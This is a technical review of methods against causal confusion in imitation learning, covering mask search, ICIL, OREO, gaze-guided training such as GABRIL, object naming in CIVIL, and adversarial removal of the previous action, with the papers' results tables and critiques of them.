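A reviewer of the paper by de Haan and colleagues asked whether the wrong policies could agree with one another and so go undetected. Suppose that five features all show the state of the brake light, and that every policy given at least one of them follows it. Only one mask in 64 then hides all five and shows the pedestrian, so the score in the important frame falls from 0.79 to 0.09 bits. That is still about ten times the score in an ordinary frame, so the expert would label the right frame, but random variation in the network's predictions could easily hide such a small signal.

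### Results on five tasks

On MountainCar and the hopper, which has 14 features and 16,384 possible masks, the search with rollouts earned nearly as much reward as a clone that never saw the previous action. It needed only tens of episodes, far fewer than GAIL. De Haan and colleagues found that the final masks included the true causes and excluded the nuisances. Rewards on the hopper varied widely because, as the researchers told the NeurIPS reviewers, it falls over with some random seeds regardless of the method.

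Spencer and colleagues' later results suggest that more demonstrations would also have solved the MountainCar problem, which would make the MountainCar result less important. Their 25 expert runs contained about 2,500 steps, while the released code trains on 300 by default, so the search may mainly be useful when demonstrations are scarce.

The inputs in the Atari games are images, and hiding single pixels would not hide an object, so De Haan and colleagues first trained a β-VAE. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them, with a penalty that encourages each number to represent something different. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown, the smallest lists whose reconstructions looked good. They trained the network on images from both expert and random play so that it could also represent states the expert never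 reached.

Compression alone lowered the reward somewhat, so the search is best compared with a clone that uses the same kind of encoder but never sees the previous action. The search matched that clone on Pong and UpNDown. On Enduro, it did much better than the clone that saw the previous action. GAIL did no better than chance on any of the three games.

To see what the search had discarded in Pong, the researchers replaced the numbers it classed as nuisances with random values and reconstructed the image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, and the digit showing the previous action changed. When they instead replaced an equally large set of numbers chosen by a random mask, the ball and paddles changed too.

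The researchers also tested a version of the dropout that Bansal and colleagues used. They kept the same masked training but skipped the search and gave the network every feature at test time. This did worse than the search on MountainCar and the hopper, and among the Atari games it improved performance only on UpNDown. The comparison may be unfair to dropout on the games, because a random mask over 30 features includes all of them only about once in a billion draws. The network had therefore almost certainly never trained on the mask it received in the test.

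Expert queries were less successful. On MountainCar and the hopper, they identified the right features and closed part of the gap to the unconfounded clone. To match that performance, DAgger needed about 20 times as many queries on MountainCar and 600 times as many on the hopper. On the Atari games, expert queries did not work. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. In Pong, for example, a policy can agree with the expert in nearly every frame and still lose the point by missing the ball.

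"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also tests starting the search from the masks that best fit the demonstrations. This helped only in the first few episodes on MountainCar and made no difference on the hopper. The method became hard to train as the number of features grew, so the Atari tests left it out.

### When a feature mixes a cause with a nuisance

The search can hide only whole features, so it needs a disentangled representation, in which each feature represents one aspect of the scene. A change of coordinates alone can mix several aspects into one feature.

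In the driving example, let P be 1 when a pedestrian is in view and L be 1 when the light is on. Suppose the learner receives P + L and P − L instead of P and L. No information is lost, but none of the four masks gives the learner the pedestrian without the light. If it receives only P + L, the value is 1 both when the pedestrian has just appeared and when they have just left, which are the two frames where the right action differs from the light. If it receives only P − L, the value is 0 both in the middle of a pedestrian's appearance and on an empty road. If it receives both, it can work out L and follow the light again.

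De Haan and colleagues tested this by applying a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three features. They allowed 30 episodes of rollouts or 20 expert queries.

| Search | Original features | Rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries | −140 | −165 |

Both searches did worse on the rotated features, and the drop was about three times as large with expert queries as with rollouts. The paper gives no spread for these averages, so the eight-point drop with rollouts may be partly due to chance.

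### Larger inputs

Wen and colleagues tried the method on their simulated robots, allowing 100 interactions with the environment. In this setting, the previous action is spread across two successive observations instead of being a separate part of the input.

| Task | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | Mask search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 ± 40 | 293 ± 83 | 145 ± 55 |
| Reacher | −79 ± 5 | −64 ± 4 | −68 ± 6 |
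| Walker2d | 363 ± 86 | 592 ± 124 | 474 ± 134 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 ± 36 | 820 ± 60 | 714 ± 132 |

On all four tasks, the search had a lower average reward than an ordinary clone with the same two observations, although only the gap on the hopper is large compared with the spread. The method could not run on the ant and the humanoid because their observations have too many dimensions. Wen and colleagues believe the rewards were lower because the method failed to learn a disentangled representation. The encoder may also have discarded information that the policy needed. A clone trained on the encoder's output would help separate these explanations, but the published comparison does not include one.

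A later experiment had better results without attempting disentanglement. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added the mask search to ACT, a network that predicts 100 robot actions at a time. A simulated robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places in the demonstrations but were absent during testing.

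| Method | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, demonstrations with one to six extra cubes at random | 91% |
| Masked network, mask found by search | 82% |
| Masked network, random mask | 48% |
| Masked network, all features visible | 2% |

The paper's text gives 88% for the search, but in the table that is the figure for touching the cube. With the extra cubes present, the search succeeded in 96% of trials and plain ACT in 89%. Varying the demonstrations worked best, but it required someone to know what to vary and to record new data.

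The gains are large, but it is doubtful that the search found the causes. The mask has 153,600 entries (512 × 15 × 20), and 50 search episodes are too few to determine that many separate weights. A random mask already more than doubled ACT's success rate, so about 40% of the improvement came without any search. The result also depends on whether the 50 episodes took place in the training scene or the test scene, which Chen and colleagues do not specify. In the training scene, the extra cubes never move, so a policy that relies on them loses no reward, and the search gets little feedback favoring masks that hide them. In the test scene, the search would have used conditions that were absent from ACT's training.

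Chen and colleagues argue that a disentangled representation is unnecessary. They prove that the expert's action is a well-defined function of its causes even when the features influence one another, as long as the action does not directly cause itself. The proof does not show that a mask can separate a cause from a nuisance within one feature, which was the difficulty in the rotated task. Their network may have avoided that difficulty because its features form a 15 × 20 grid over the image. Cubes in fixed places mostly affect their own parts of the grid, so a mask can hide some cubes without hiding the red one.

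### What the search requires from people

The search with rollouts needs no expert labels, but it does need a score for each run and a place where failed runs do no harm. At the start, every feature is hidden in half of the masks, so in the driving example, half of the first test drives would use a policy that gets no information about pedestrians. One of the paper's reviewers also warned that running a partly trained policy to collect rewards may be unsafe in the real world.

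The search with expert queries takes little of the expert's time. At one label per second, the 20 queries in the MountainCar test would take 20 seconds. However, the same reviewer doubted that people could answer reliably about isolated states, since they would have to imagine what they would do in a situation they had not driven into. Running the policies to collect those states can also be dangerous, as it can with DAgger.

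*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose a mask by varying the state in which each run starts. The method needs no expert queries or rewards, but it still needs disentangled features.

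## Finding those features without querying the expert again

If the expert can't be queried again, an engineer needs other evidence about which features the expert responded to. This evidence can come from control over how each demonstration starts, from demonstrations recorded in several places, or from scored test runs. The engineer can also make the policy use every object in the scene, without finding out which ones matter.

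### Randomising how each demonstration starts

Partway through a run, almost every variable depends on earlier events, so nearly all of them correlate. Nothing in the run precedes the first step, however. If the engineer draws the starting state at random, any feature that correlates with it must depend on it. Pfrommer and colleagues use this fact to choose a mask:

1. Run a random policy and train a β-VAE on the images to extract features.
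2. Record N expert demonstrations, each from a random starting state. Every possible starting state must have some chance of occurring.
3. For each variable of the underlying state, such as an object's position, test across the N runs whether its starting value is related to each feature of the first observation.
4. Test whether the same starting value is related to any of the expert's first H actions, where H covers the expert's reaction time.
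5. Keep a feature if at least one state variable is related both to it and to the actions. Mask all other features.
6. Train an ordinary clone on the masked observations.

The tests use Hoeffding's D, which ranges from −0.5 to 1, with positive values indicating statistical dependence. Each run contributes one pair of values to each test, so longer runs add no evidence.

Suppose a coin toss determines whether a pedestrian is in view when a drive starts. Both the pedestrian feature and the driver's braking depend on the toss, so the method keeps that feature. The dashboard light shows whether the brake was pressed before the drive started, which doesn't depend on the toss, so the method masks it. If the recordings instead started at random moments of the invented drive, the light would be on in 95% of the starts with a pedestrian and about 1% of the others, so the method would keep the light.

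Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost surely keeps every feature that influences the expert. It may also keep some nuisances, such as a pedestrian's shadow, which depends on where the pedestrian is and so passes both tests even if the driver never looks at it. They also prove that randomising the start never stops the method from masking a nuisance it would otherwise have masked, and that in some systems the method masks a nuisance only if the start is randomised.

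The proofs require continuous variables and an expert who follows the same rule at every step and reacts only to observations that come from the underlying state. With finite data, a weak but real dependence can fall below the test's threshold, so the method masks a true cause. The starting states also have to include the situations that matter. If no drive starts with a pedestrian in view, the pedestrian feature never varies in the first frame and the method masks it.

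Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks with a control program as the expert. In CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), a coloured square in the corner of the image showed the previous force. In Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm to a target), the position of a red dot showed the previous two torques. The masked policy did much better than an ordinary clone on both tasks. On CartPole it came close to a clone trained with the corner covered by hand. A gap remained on Reacher, which the researchers attribute to imperfect separation of the features. They report the results only as curves, averaged over five runs.

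The planted cue was easy for this method to mask. There is no previous action at the first step, so the researchers filled the square and the dot with random values. This made the cue pure noise at the only step where the method tests features. A trail of the car's past positions would be harder to mask, because at the first step it shows where the car is, and the driver does respond to that.

The main drawback is the number of demonstrations required. The 1,000 CartPole runs last five seconds each and the 2,000 Reacher runs last ten, so a person would need about 83 minutes for CartPole and 5.6 hours for Reacher, plus the time to set up the start of each run.

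### Comparing several sources of demonstrations

If the demonstrations come from several places, a nuisance variable may behave differently in each while the expert's rule stays the same. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, use hospitals as an example. In some hospitals, patients with an irrelevant second illness may receive a treatment more often. A policy that relies on that illness would fail in a hospital where fewer patients have it.

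Their method, ICIL, splits each observation into a state s, which determines the expert's action, and noise η. One encoder for s serves every environment, and each environment has its own encoder for η. Training combines five objectives:

- A classifier predicts from s which environment an observation came from, and the encoder learns to make this impossible.
- Together with the action, s and η must predict the next observation.
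- s and η must share as little information as possible.
- The policy must predict the expert's action from s alone.
- The policy's predicted next observation must resemble the expert's observations.

A small example shows why a second environment helps. Suppose the right action equals a number x, and the observation contains both x and a copy multiplied by c. A policy that outputs w₁x + w₂cx is always right if w₁ + w₂c = 1. With c = 1, any weights that add up to 1 work, so it is impossible to tell from that environment's recordings which input the expert uses. If the policy must also be right in a second environment with c = 2, the only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

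If c is 1 in both environments, the second one adds nothing. The policy may settle on w₁ = w₂ = ½, and in a new environment with c = −1 its output is always zero. This is a serious limitation for causal confusion, because a dashboard light, like any other record of the previous action, usually works the same way in every environment. Demonstrations from ten cities would still support the rule "brake when the light is on". Bica and colleagues state that the method needs at least two environments that differ in how the nuisance behaves.

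The opposite problem, in which the encoder discards a feature that the expert relies on, can also occur. If pedestrians appear in 20% of frames in one city and 5% in another, they help the classifier tell the cities apart, so the first objective pushes the encoder to discard them. The objective of predicting the expert's action pushes it to keep them, and the result depends on how the engineer weights the two. Bica and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that s has the same distribution everywhere, which seems doubtful for real hospitals or cities.

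Their control experiments closely resemble the example with x. On three tasks, they added copies of three true state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by a random number between −1 and 1 in testing. In a fourth task, an Atari game, they rotated the images ten degrees left or right in training and not at all in testing. ICIL consistently outperformed the other methods with 1 to 20 demonstrations from each environment. An ordinary clone trained on both environments also gets data showing that the copies are unreliable, so ICIL's advantage comes from using that data better.

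They also tested ICIL on intensive-care records, where the policy had to predict whether clinicians put a patient on a ventilator. They added variables that matched the clinician's decision with probability 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training sets and 0.8 in the test set. If the variables showed the opposite decision the rest of the time, a policy that predicted the reverse of what they showed would be right in 90% and 80% of training cases but only 20% of test cases. ICIL agreed with the clinicians in 85.5% of test cases and the clone in 78.3%. The clone scored far above 20%, so it relied only partly on the added variables.

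Invariant risk minimisation, a simpler approach from supervised learning, adds a penalty to an existing method whenever the same final layer is not the best one in every environment. On the hospital data, it changed the accuracy of four existing methods by between −2.8 and +0.8 percentage points and often made training less stable.

### Hiding whole objects during training

OREO (object-aware regularisation) hides random objects during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them. It does not try to identify the causes. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) first train a VQ-VAE, a network that divides an image into a grid of cells and describes each cell with one of 512 learned codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes.

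The policy then trains by behavioural cloning. For each image, every code has a 50% chance of being hidden, which sets all of its cells in the policy's features to zero. The remaining features are doubled to keep the total signal about the same. At test time, no codes are hidden.

Hiding whole objects matters because neighbouring cells carry the same information. If the dashboard light covers four cells and ordinary dropout hides each one with probability 0.5, the light disappears completely in only 1 of 16 training examples. If the four cells share a code, OREO hides the light in half of the examples. In a quarter of all examples, the pedestrian is visible and the light is not, so the policy has to learn to respond to the pedestrian.

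The light returns at test time, however, and a flexible network could learn to follow it whenever it is visible. Pfrommer and colleagues similarly object that OREO weakens a policy's reliance on a nuisance without eliminating it. Codes can also group the wrong things together. If the dashboard light and the tail lights of the car ahead share a code, the policy never trains on one without the other.

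Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action displayed on the screen, as in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. OREO did better than the clone on 25 games and worse on Asterix and Breakout. Its mean score was 105.6% against the clone's 73.2%, but a few games with large gains account for much of the difference, and the median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%. The researchers' own version of the original mask search averaged 71.7% without rollouts, and 100 episodes of rollouts improved it only slightly.

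The same researchers also ran the games without the planted action, which makes it possible to see how much harm the cue did.

| Method | Mean score, original games | Mean score, previous action shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 82.0% | 73.2% | −8.8 |
| Dropout (single cells) | 91.5% | 79.0% | −12.5 |
| DropBlock (square patches) | 99.0% | 91.7% | −7.3 |
| OREO | 114.9% | 105.6% | −9.3 |

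Showing the previous action hurt OREO about as much as it hurt the clone. OREO produced better policies in both versions of the games, but these averages provide no evidence that it protected them from the planted cue. Part of its benefit may come from handling nuisances already in the original games. In Pong, for example, a clone trained with the score visible played badly when the researchers covered the score, while a clone trained with the score covered played well either way.

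In the CARLA driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations, OREO raised the success rate on straight routes from 75% to 87%, while ordinary dropout reached 82%. On routes with one turn, OREO raised it from 43% to 70%, and dropout reached 59%. On full navigation, OREO raised it from 17% to 36%, and dropout reached 30%. With moving obstacles, OREO raised it from 18% to 30%, and dropout reached 26%. Over four training runs per method, OREO's lead over dropout clearly exceeds the variation between runs only on routes with one turn.

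OREO doubles the training time, from three hours to six on the Atari data, but needs no more of the expert's time. With only five demonstrations, it lost its advantage over the other forms of dropout, probably because the VQ-VAE had too little data. OREO also works only on images.

### Choosing a mask from scored test runs

Causal-ACT, Chen and colleagues' mask search inside ACT, also needs no expert after the demonstrations. It replaces the expert's labels with a score from 1 to 4 for each test run, with one point each for touching the cube, lifting it, attempting the handover and completing it. Fifty runs of eight seconds take under seven minutes, although on a real robot someone would also have to reset the scene and score each run.

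The success rates at each stage show more clearly what the search contributed. They were measured in the test scene, which does not include the six irrelevant cubes.

| Method | Touched | Lifted | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Random mask | 91% | 82% | 48% |
| Mask found by search | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| All features visible | 10% | 8% | 2% |

Up to the lift, a random mask worked about as well as the chosen one, so nearly all of the search's benefit came during the handover. After lifting the cube, the robot completed the handover 98% of the time with the chosen mask and 59% with a random one.

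The 2% success rate with every feature visible is weaker evidence than it looks that the mask removes something harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest two causes: too much irrelevant information, and a lack of training with all the features present. The second is more convincing, because the irrelevant cubes were absent from the test scene. As in the dropout test on the Atari games, the network had almost certainly never trained on the full set of features, since practically every training mask showed about half of them. The published algorithm also does not rescale the features as OREO does.

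The comparison with more varied demonstrations also depends on how they vary. When every demonstration had six extra cubes and only the cubes' colours and positions changed, the success rate was 34% instead of 91%. The search therefore did better than demonstrations whose variation stayed far from the test scene.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many possible masks to try them all and call for a more efficient way to choose among them. All their results come from one simulated task, with a scripted expert that knew the exact state of the scene.

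### What each method needs

| Method | Control of resets | Several environments | Separable features or objects | Rollouts or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-state interventions | Yes, while the expert demonstrates | No | Yes, features | Random-policy runs to train the encoder, no rewards |
| ICIL | No | Yes, at least two | The encoder must be able to separate state from noise | No |
| OREO | No | No | Yes, objects | No |
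| Causal-ACT | To repeat the test runs | No | Not according to Chen and colleagues | Yes, 50 scored runs |

An engineer who has only old recordings from a single source and cannot run the policy is limited to OREO. Park and colleagues found that held-out accuracy did not track game score on Pong either, so the engineer should check the result by editing recorded images instead.

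## Having the expert point out what matters

An expert who is still giving demonstrations can also indicate what they respond to. An eye tracker can record where they look, or they can mark and name the objects that matter. The policy needs these cues only during training. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) notes that gaze used this way requires no further interaction with the expert.

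### Gaze as a training target

*GABRIL* trains a policy so that its visual features are most active where the demonstrator looked:

1. Record the gaze point (xᵢ, yᵢ) for every frame i of the demonstrations.
2. Build a gaze map gᵢ by adding a Gaussian bump at the current gaze point and weaker, wider bumps at the gaze points from the k frames before and after: Σⱼ α^|j| N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|) I), for j from −k to k. Scale the result to lie between 0 and 1.
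3. Compute a map of the policy's own activity, φ(ψ(oᵢ)). Here ψ is the image encoder, and φ averages the absolute values of its last layer over the channels, applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image.
4. Train the policy to minimise L_BC + λ · (1/NM) Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖², where L_BC is the ordinary cloning loss, N is the number of frames and M the number of pixels.

With α = 0.7, the value used for the Atari games, a gaze point three frames away has about a third of the weight of the current one. Later gaze points count too, because people often look at an object shortly before it becomes important.

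The method's theory assumes that nuisance variables do not affect gaze. If that is true, they cannot affect a policy whose features contain only the information in the gaze map. But a driver may look at a traffic light the same way whether it is red or green, so a policy needs more information than the gaze map provides. The practical version therefore lets the encoder keep other information, and the guarantee no longer applies. A nuisance variable can also produce weak activity that later layers amplify.

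The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games and tested the method with and without the previous action on the screen. They also combined it with OREO, which hides whole objects during training, and with gaze-modulated dropout (GMD), an older method that uses gaze to decide which features to hide. The first two columns of figures show the average improvement over a clone trained on the same version of the games. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of its own score each method lost, on average, when the previous action was on the screen.

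| Method | Gain, original games | Gain, previous action shown | Score lost to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | – | – | 30% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% | 25% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |
| OREO + GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% | 24% |
| GMD + GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% | 23% |

GABRIL and OREO helped equally on the original games, but only GABRIL reduced the harm from the planted cue, by about a quarter. Adding OREO to GABRIL raised scores further but gave no more protection from the cue.

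For the driving test, the researchers used 71 minutes of human driving in the CARLA simulator, on ten tasks chosen because they could cause causal confusion. GABRIL improved on the clone's driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones, with only one trained model per method. The larger figures in the abstract, 179% for Atari and 76% for driving, compare GABRIL's gain over cloning with the gains of other methods.

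GABRIL still worked reasonably well on two Atari games when only 20% of the gaze data was available. How well it handles misleading gaze is unknown, because the researchers discarded every episode in which the player was distracted. They also say the method is not designed for the copycat problem. For example, a player may watch their own paddle, whose movement across several frames reveals the previous action.

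### Marking and naming objects

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, let the demonstrator say what matters. In their main example, a person teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The procedure has two training phases:

1. The person attaches small printed markers, whose positions a camera can track, to the relevant objects.
2. The person demonstrates the task and names the important objects aloud, for example by saying "pick up the cup".
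3. The person removes the markers, and software paints over them in the recorded images.
4. A segmentation model finds the named and marked objects. Everything outside the boxes around them turns black.
5. In the first phase, an encoder and a policy train on these masked images. Some of the encoder's features must match the marker positions, while the rest can represent anything that helps predict the action, such as whether a light is on.
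6. In the second phase, the encoder stays fixed, and a new network learns to produce the same features from the original images. The robot uses this network when it acts, so it no longer needs markers or speech.

The last step can bring back the original problem. If the cup always stands next to the bowl, the new network can learn to locate the cup by finding the bowl. To prevent this, the bowl has to move independently of the cup in at least some of the images. Dai and colleagues allow for extra "play data", in which the person marks and names objects in new scenes without demonstrating the task. This takes less work than recording new demonstrations.

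In Dai and colleagues' real-robot tests, another method succeeded in less than 15% of trials on every task, even though it received separate images of the relevant objects. It also kept features from the whole scene, and the researchers suggest that 20 demonstrations were too few for it to learn to ignore everything but those objects. They also suggest that it often failed to detect the objects while the robot was moving.

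Ten students took part in the user study, and eight had interacted with robots before. They taught a robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. They had five minutes for ordinary demonstrations and five for demonstrations with markers and speech. The second five minutes included attaching markers and collecting any play data.

| | Ordinary cloning | CIVIL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in five minutes | about 11 | about 9 |
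| Time per demonstration | about 27 s | about 33 s |
| Demonstrations used for training | 15 | 13 |
| Success rate | about 40% | over 77% |
| Failed to pick up the cup | 48% | 15% |

Attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds. Each training set represented about seven minutes of teaching, so the comparison is fair in terms of human time. However, the researchers tested each method in only nine scenes, with three training runs, and they pooled the participants' demonstrations, so the results do not show how much success depends on who is teaching. The marker positions also helped the robot grasp more precisely, so some of the improvement may not come from reduced causal confusion.

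### Letting a vision-language model choose the objects

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the person's cues with the output of a vision-language model, an AI model trained on images and text. The model first receives 25 frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that could appear. A detector then tracks those objects through the recording. Whenever an object enters or leaves the scene, the model receives the current frame and the expert's action, and selects the objects that matter for that action.

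The chosen objects become a map g much like GABRIL's, with a bump at each object's current position and weaker, wider bumps at its earlier positions. The loss is L_BC + λ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖, where ψ is the policy's feature map and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The second term penalises activity outside the chosen areas but does not require activity inside them.

Gong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on GABRIL, tested the method on GABRIL's driving data. On familiar routes, it scored 62.36, compared with 47.83 for cloning. On unfamiliar routes, it scored 30.17, compared with 12.20. It beat the best of six methods that used human gaze by about 2.2 and 1.7 points, but those margins are smaller than the standard errors of its own scores (3.89 and 2.83). It therefore performed about as well as the best of them, with only weak evidence that it is better. It also had the highest average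 scores, 44.73 and 26.76, when icons at the top of the image showed the previous action.

Much of the improvement came from carrying objects over from earlier frames. Without this, the score was 49.83 on familiar routes and 16.04 on unfamiliar ones, a little above cloning. The detector sometimes misses an object, and a map based on a single frame then marks it as irrelevant. Earlier positions partly fill these gaps.

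The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm, using two tasks with and without distracting objects in the background. With distractors, the arm lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 attempts and moved a pot in 6 of 10 when it used the method, compared with 1 and 0 when it used the clone. These are small samples, and the method was not entirely automatic, because the researchers had to train a separate detector to recognise the robot's gripper.

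The vision-language model's choice of relevant objects is updated only when the set of visible objects changes. Gong and colleagues point out that this can miss a pedestrian who steps from the pavement onto the crossing. If the model had labelled the pedestrian irrelevant, training would penalise the policy's response to them just when the driver brakes. The model also labels what *should* matter for the action, which may differ from what this expert responded to.

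### Where people look and what they respond to

All the gaze-based methods assume that people look at the causes of their actions. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews evidence that this assumption often fails. Drivers can look straight at something without noticing it. For example, some pull out at junctions in front of an approaching motorcycle that they "looked but failed to see". Drivers also respond to things they are not looking at, and experienced ones can steer using peripheral vision alone. A gaze map may therefore leave out the lane markings that guide the steering.

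A wider Gaussian would include more of what people see without looking at it directly. *Eyes on the Road* (2026) supports this with a study of motorcyclists and other two-wheeler riders in Indian traffic, in which objects spent more time in the riders' central vision than at the exact point of gaze. But a wider Gaussian would also include more nuisances. GABRIL's driving images are 320 pixels wide, with γ set to 30. If a driver looked at the speedometer, a brake light 30 pixels away would still get 61% of the maximum weight.

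Gaze can also be a result of the decision. In a virtual-reality driving task, *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers* (2023) found that gaze alone often predicted whether a driver was about to turn left or right, although the relationship was less direct on real roads. A policy that receives the gaze map as an input could learn to infer the driver's decision from it, as it might from the brake light. GABRIL avoids this by using gaze only as a training target. In GABRIL's Atari tests, a method that added the gaze map to the input did slightly worse on average than ordinary cloning, which is consistent with this problem but does not prove it.

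In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of misleading gaze. They asked people to move cutlery with their own hands and with several devices for recording robot demonstrations. People looked mainly at the objects when they used their hands, but looked at the gripper much more often when they controlled a separate robot through a "leader" arm.

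The researchers then trained a separate gaze predictor on each device's data and scrambled the parts of the training images far from the predicted gaze. Every policy learned from the same robot demonstrations, so only the source of the gaze differed. The table gives success rates over 16 trials.

| Source of gaze | Pick | Place | Pick, with distractors | Place, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
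| No gaze | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Own hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Leader arm alone | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Leader arm controlling a robot | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Gaze recorded during natural movement made the policy much more robust to distractors, but gaze recorded during remote control was worse than no gaze. Remote operators had to watch the gripper to control it. The robot already has its gripper's position, so a map centred on the gripper adds little information and can hide the object the robot needs to reach. Ishida and colleagues add that gaze divided between several things may also be harder to predict, which would make the training images worse.

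Telling people to look at the object while picking and at its destination while placing shifted their gaze towards both. It is not yet known whether this also produces better policies. Giving such instructions requires knowing in advance what matters, so the gaze reflects the instructor's beliefs and is weaker evidence of what the expert responds to.

### When the stated reasons are incomplete

People may also be wrong about their reasons. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* found that people's choices of which patients to treat often conflicted with the policies they endorsed afterwards. The researchers suspect that people form their preferences in response to the options they are given instead of applying a fixed rule. This evidence applies more to complex decisions than to CIVIL's kitchen tasks, because naming a cup while reaching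 for it is much easier than stating a general policy for allocating treatment.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, but they did not test either mistake. If a driver mentions the brake light as well as the pedestrian, both stay visible and the policy can still learn the wrong rule, as in ordinary cloning. If the driver mentions pedestrians but forgets traffic lights, the masked images show the car stopping at red lights for no visible reason, and more demonstrations with the same omission would not help. GABRIL and AutoFocus-IL are less strict, because the cloning loss can outweigh the penalty if an overlooked object is useful enough for predicting the action.

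### Expert time compared with action queries

None of these studies compares its cues with asking the expert for actions. Recording gaze adds almost no time to a demonstration once the eye tracker is working, but people may have to repeat episodes where they were distracted. CIVIL's markers and speech added about six seconds per demonstration. AutoFocus-IL needs computation but no annotation from the expert.

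In the pedestrian example, DAgger needed 143 labels, or about two and a half minutes at one label per second. Saying "I'm braking for the pedestrian" takes a few seconds and could exclude the brake light from every recorded frame. It also avoids test-driving a policy that does not brake. But the driver has to give the right reason, whereas labeling an action only requires knowing what to do.

A few action queries can check whether the expert's stated reasons are complete. An engineer could take 20 recorded frames, erase from each an object the expert did not mention, and ask for the expert's action with and without the object. At one label per second, the 40 answers would take less than a minute. If erasing an object changes the expert's action, the expert left out a cause.

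## Training a policy not to repeat the previous action

If the nuisance variable is the expert's previous action, an engineer can change the training so that copying that action no longer helps. Several methods do this using only the recorded demonstrations, so they need no more of the expert's time.

### Why copying wins during training

In the red-light example from Wen and colleagues, suppose the driver brakes in the first 50 frames of a 100-frame recording and accelerates in the rest. The policy receives the current camera image and the one before it, and can tell whether the driver was braking or accelerating by whether the view has moved between them. A policy that infers the last action this way and repeats it is wrong only in frame 51, when the light has just changed. In a rollout, the car starts at rest, so the view is unchanged, the policy keeps braking, and the car never moves.

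In driving, the expert's actions correlate strongly over time, which is the first condition for the copycat problem. Chuang and colleagues measured how much the action changes between frames in CARLA100, a dataset of 100 hours of simulated driving. The squared change was below 0.001 in 68.8% of frames and at least 0.1 in only 9.0%. The second condition is that the policy can recover past actions from its input, which it usually cannot do from a single image.

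As with the brake light, training favours copying the previous action if the right rule has a higher error on the recordings. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about the copycat problem. Copying has an error of 1% here, so training favours it over a network that misreads the colour of the light in 2% of frames.

### Removing the previous action from the features

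The 2020 method by Wen and colleagues splits the policy into an encoder E, which turns the observation history into features eₜ, and a decoder F, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary D, learns to predict the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the features. The encoder is trained to make that prediction inaccurate while keeping the information the decoder needs to choose the current action.

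The simplest adversary, which penalises any information about the previous action in the policy's features, would remove too much. In the traffic-light recording, the current action is the same as the previous one in 99 frames out of 100, so features that reveal the right action also reveal most of the previous one. Features that contain exactly the right action carry 0.93 bits about the previous action, compared with 1 bit for features that contain the previous action itself. The adversary would therefore penalise the right policy almost as heavily as one that copies the previous action.

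Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the current action aₜ, making it a target-conditioned adversary. The adversary can now infer most of the previous action from aₜ alone, so training doesn't reward the encoder for removing information that the two actions share. Given the current action, the right features carry no information about the previous action, while the copycat's features carry 0.07 bits, all from frame 51, the one frame where copying is a mistake.

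The method also includes an information bottleneck. For each history, the encoder outputs a mean μₜ and a spread σₜ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a standard normal, so the encoder pays for every bit it passes on. This discourages it from passing on other nuisances, too. The full objective is

min over E, F, max over D: 𝔼[ L(F(eₜ), aₜ) + λ KL(p(eₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α L(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁) ],

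where L is the squared error. The first term is ordinary cloning, the second is the bottleneck, and the third is the adversary's error, which D reduces and E increases. In the experiments α was 2 and λ was 0.001. The researchers first trained the encoder against the adversary, then added the bottleneck.

They tested the method on the same six simulated robots they used in their copycat measurements. The table gives average rewards over five training runs, including those for versions of the method with parts left out.

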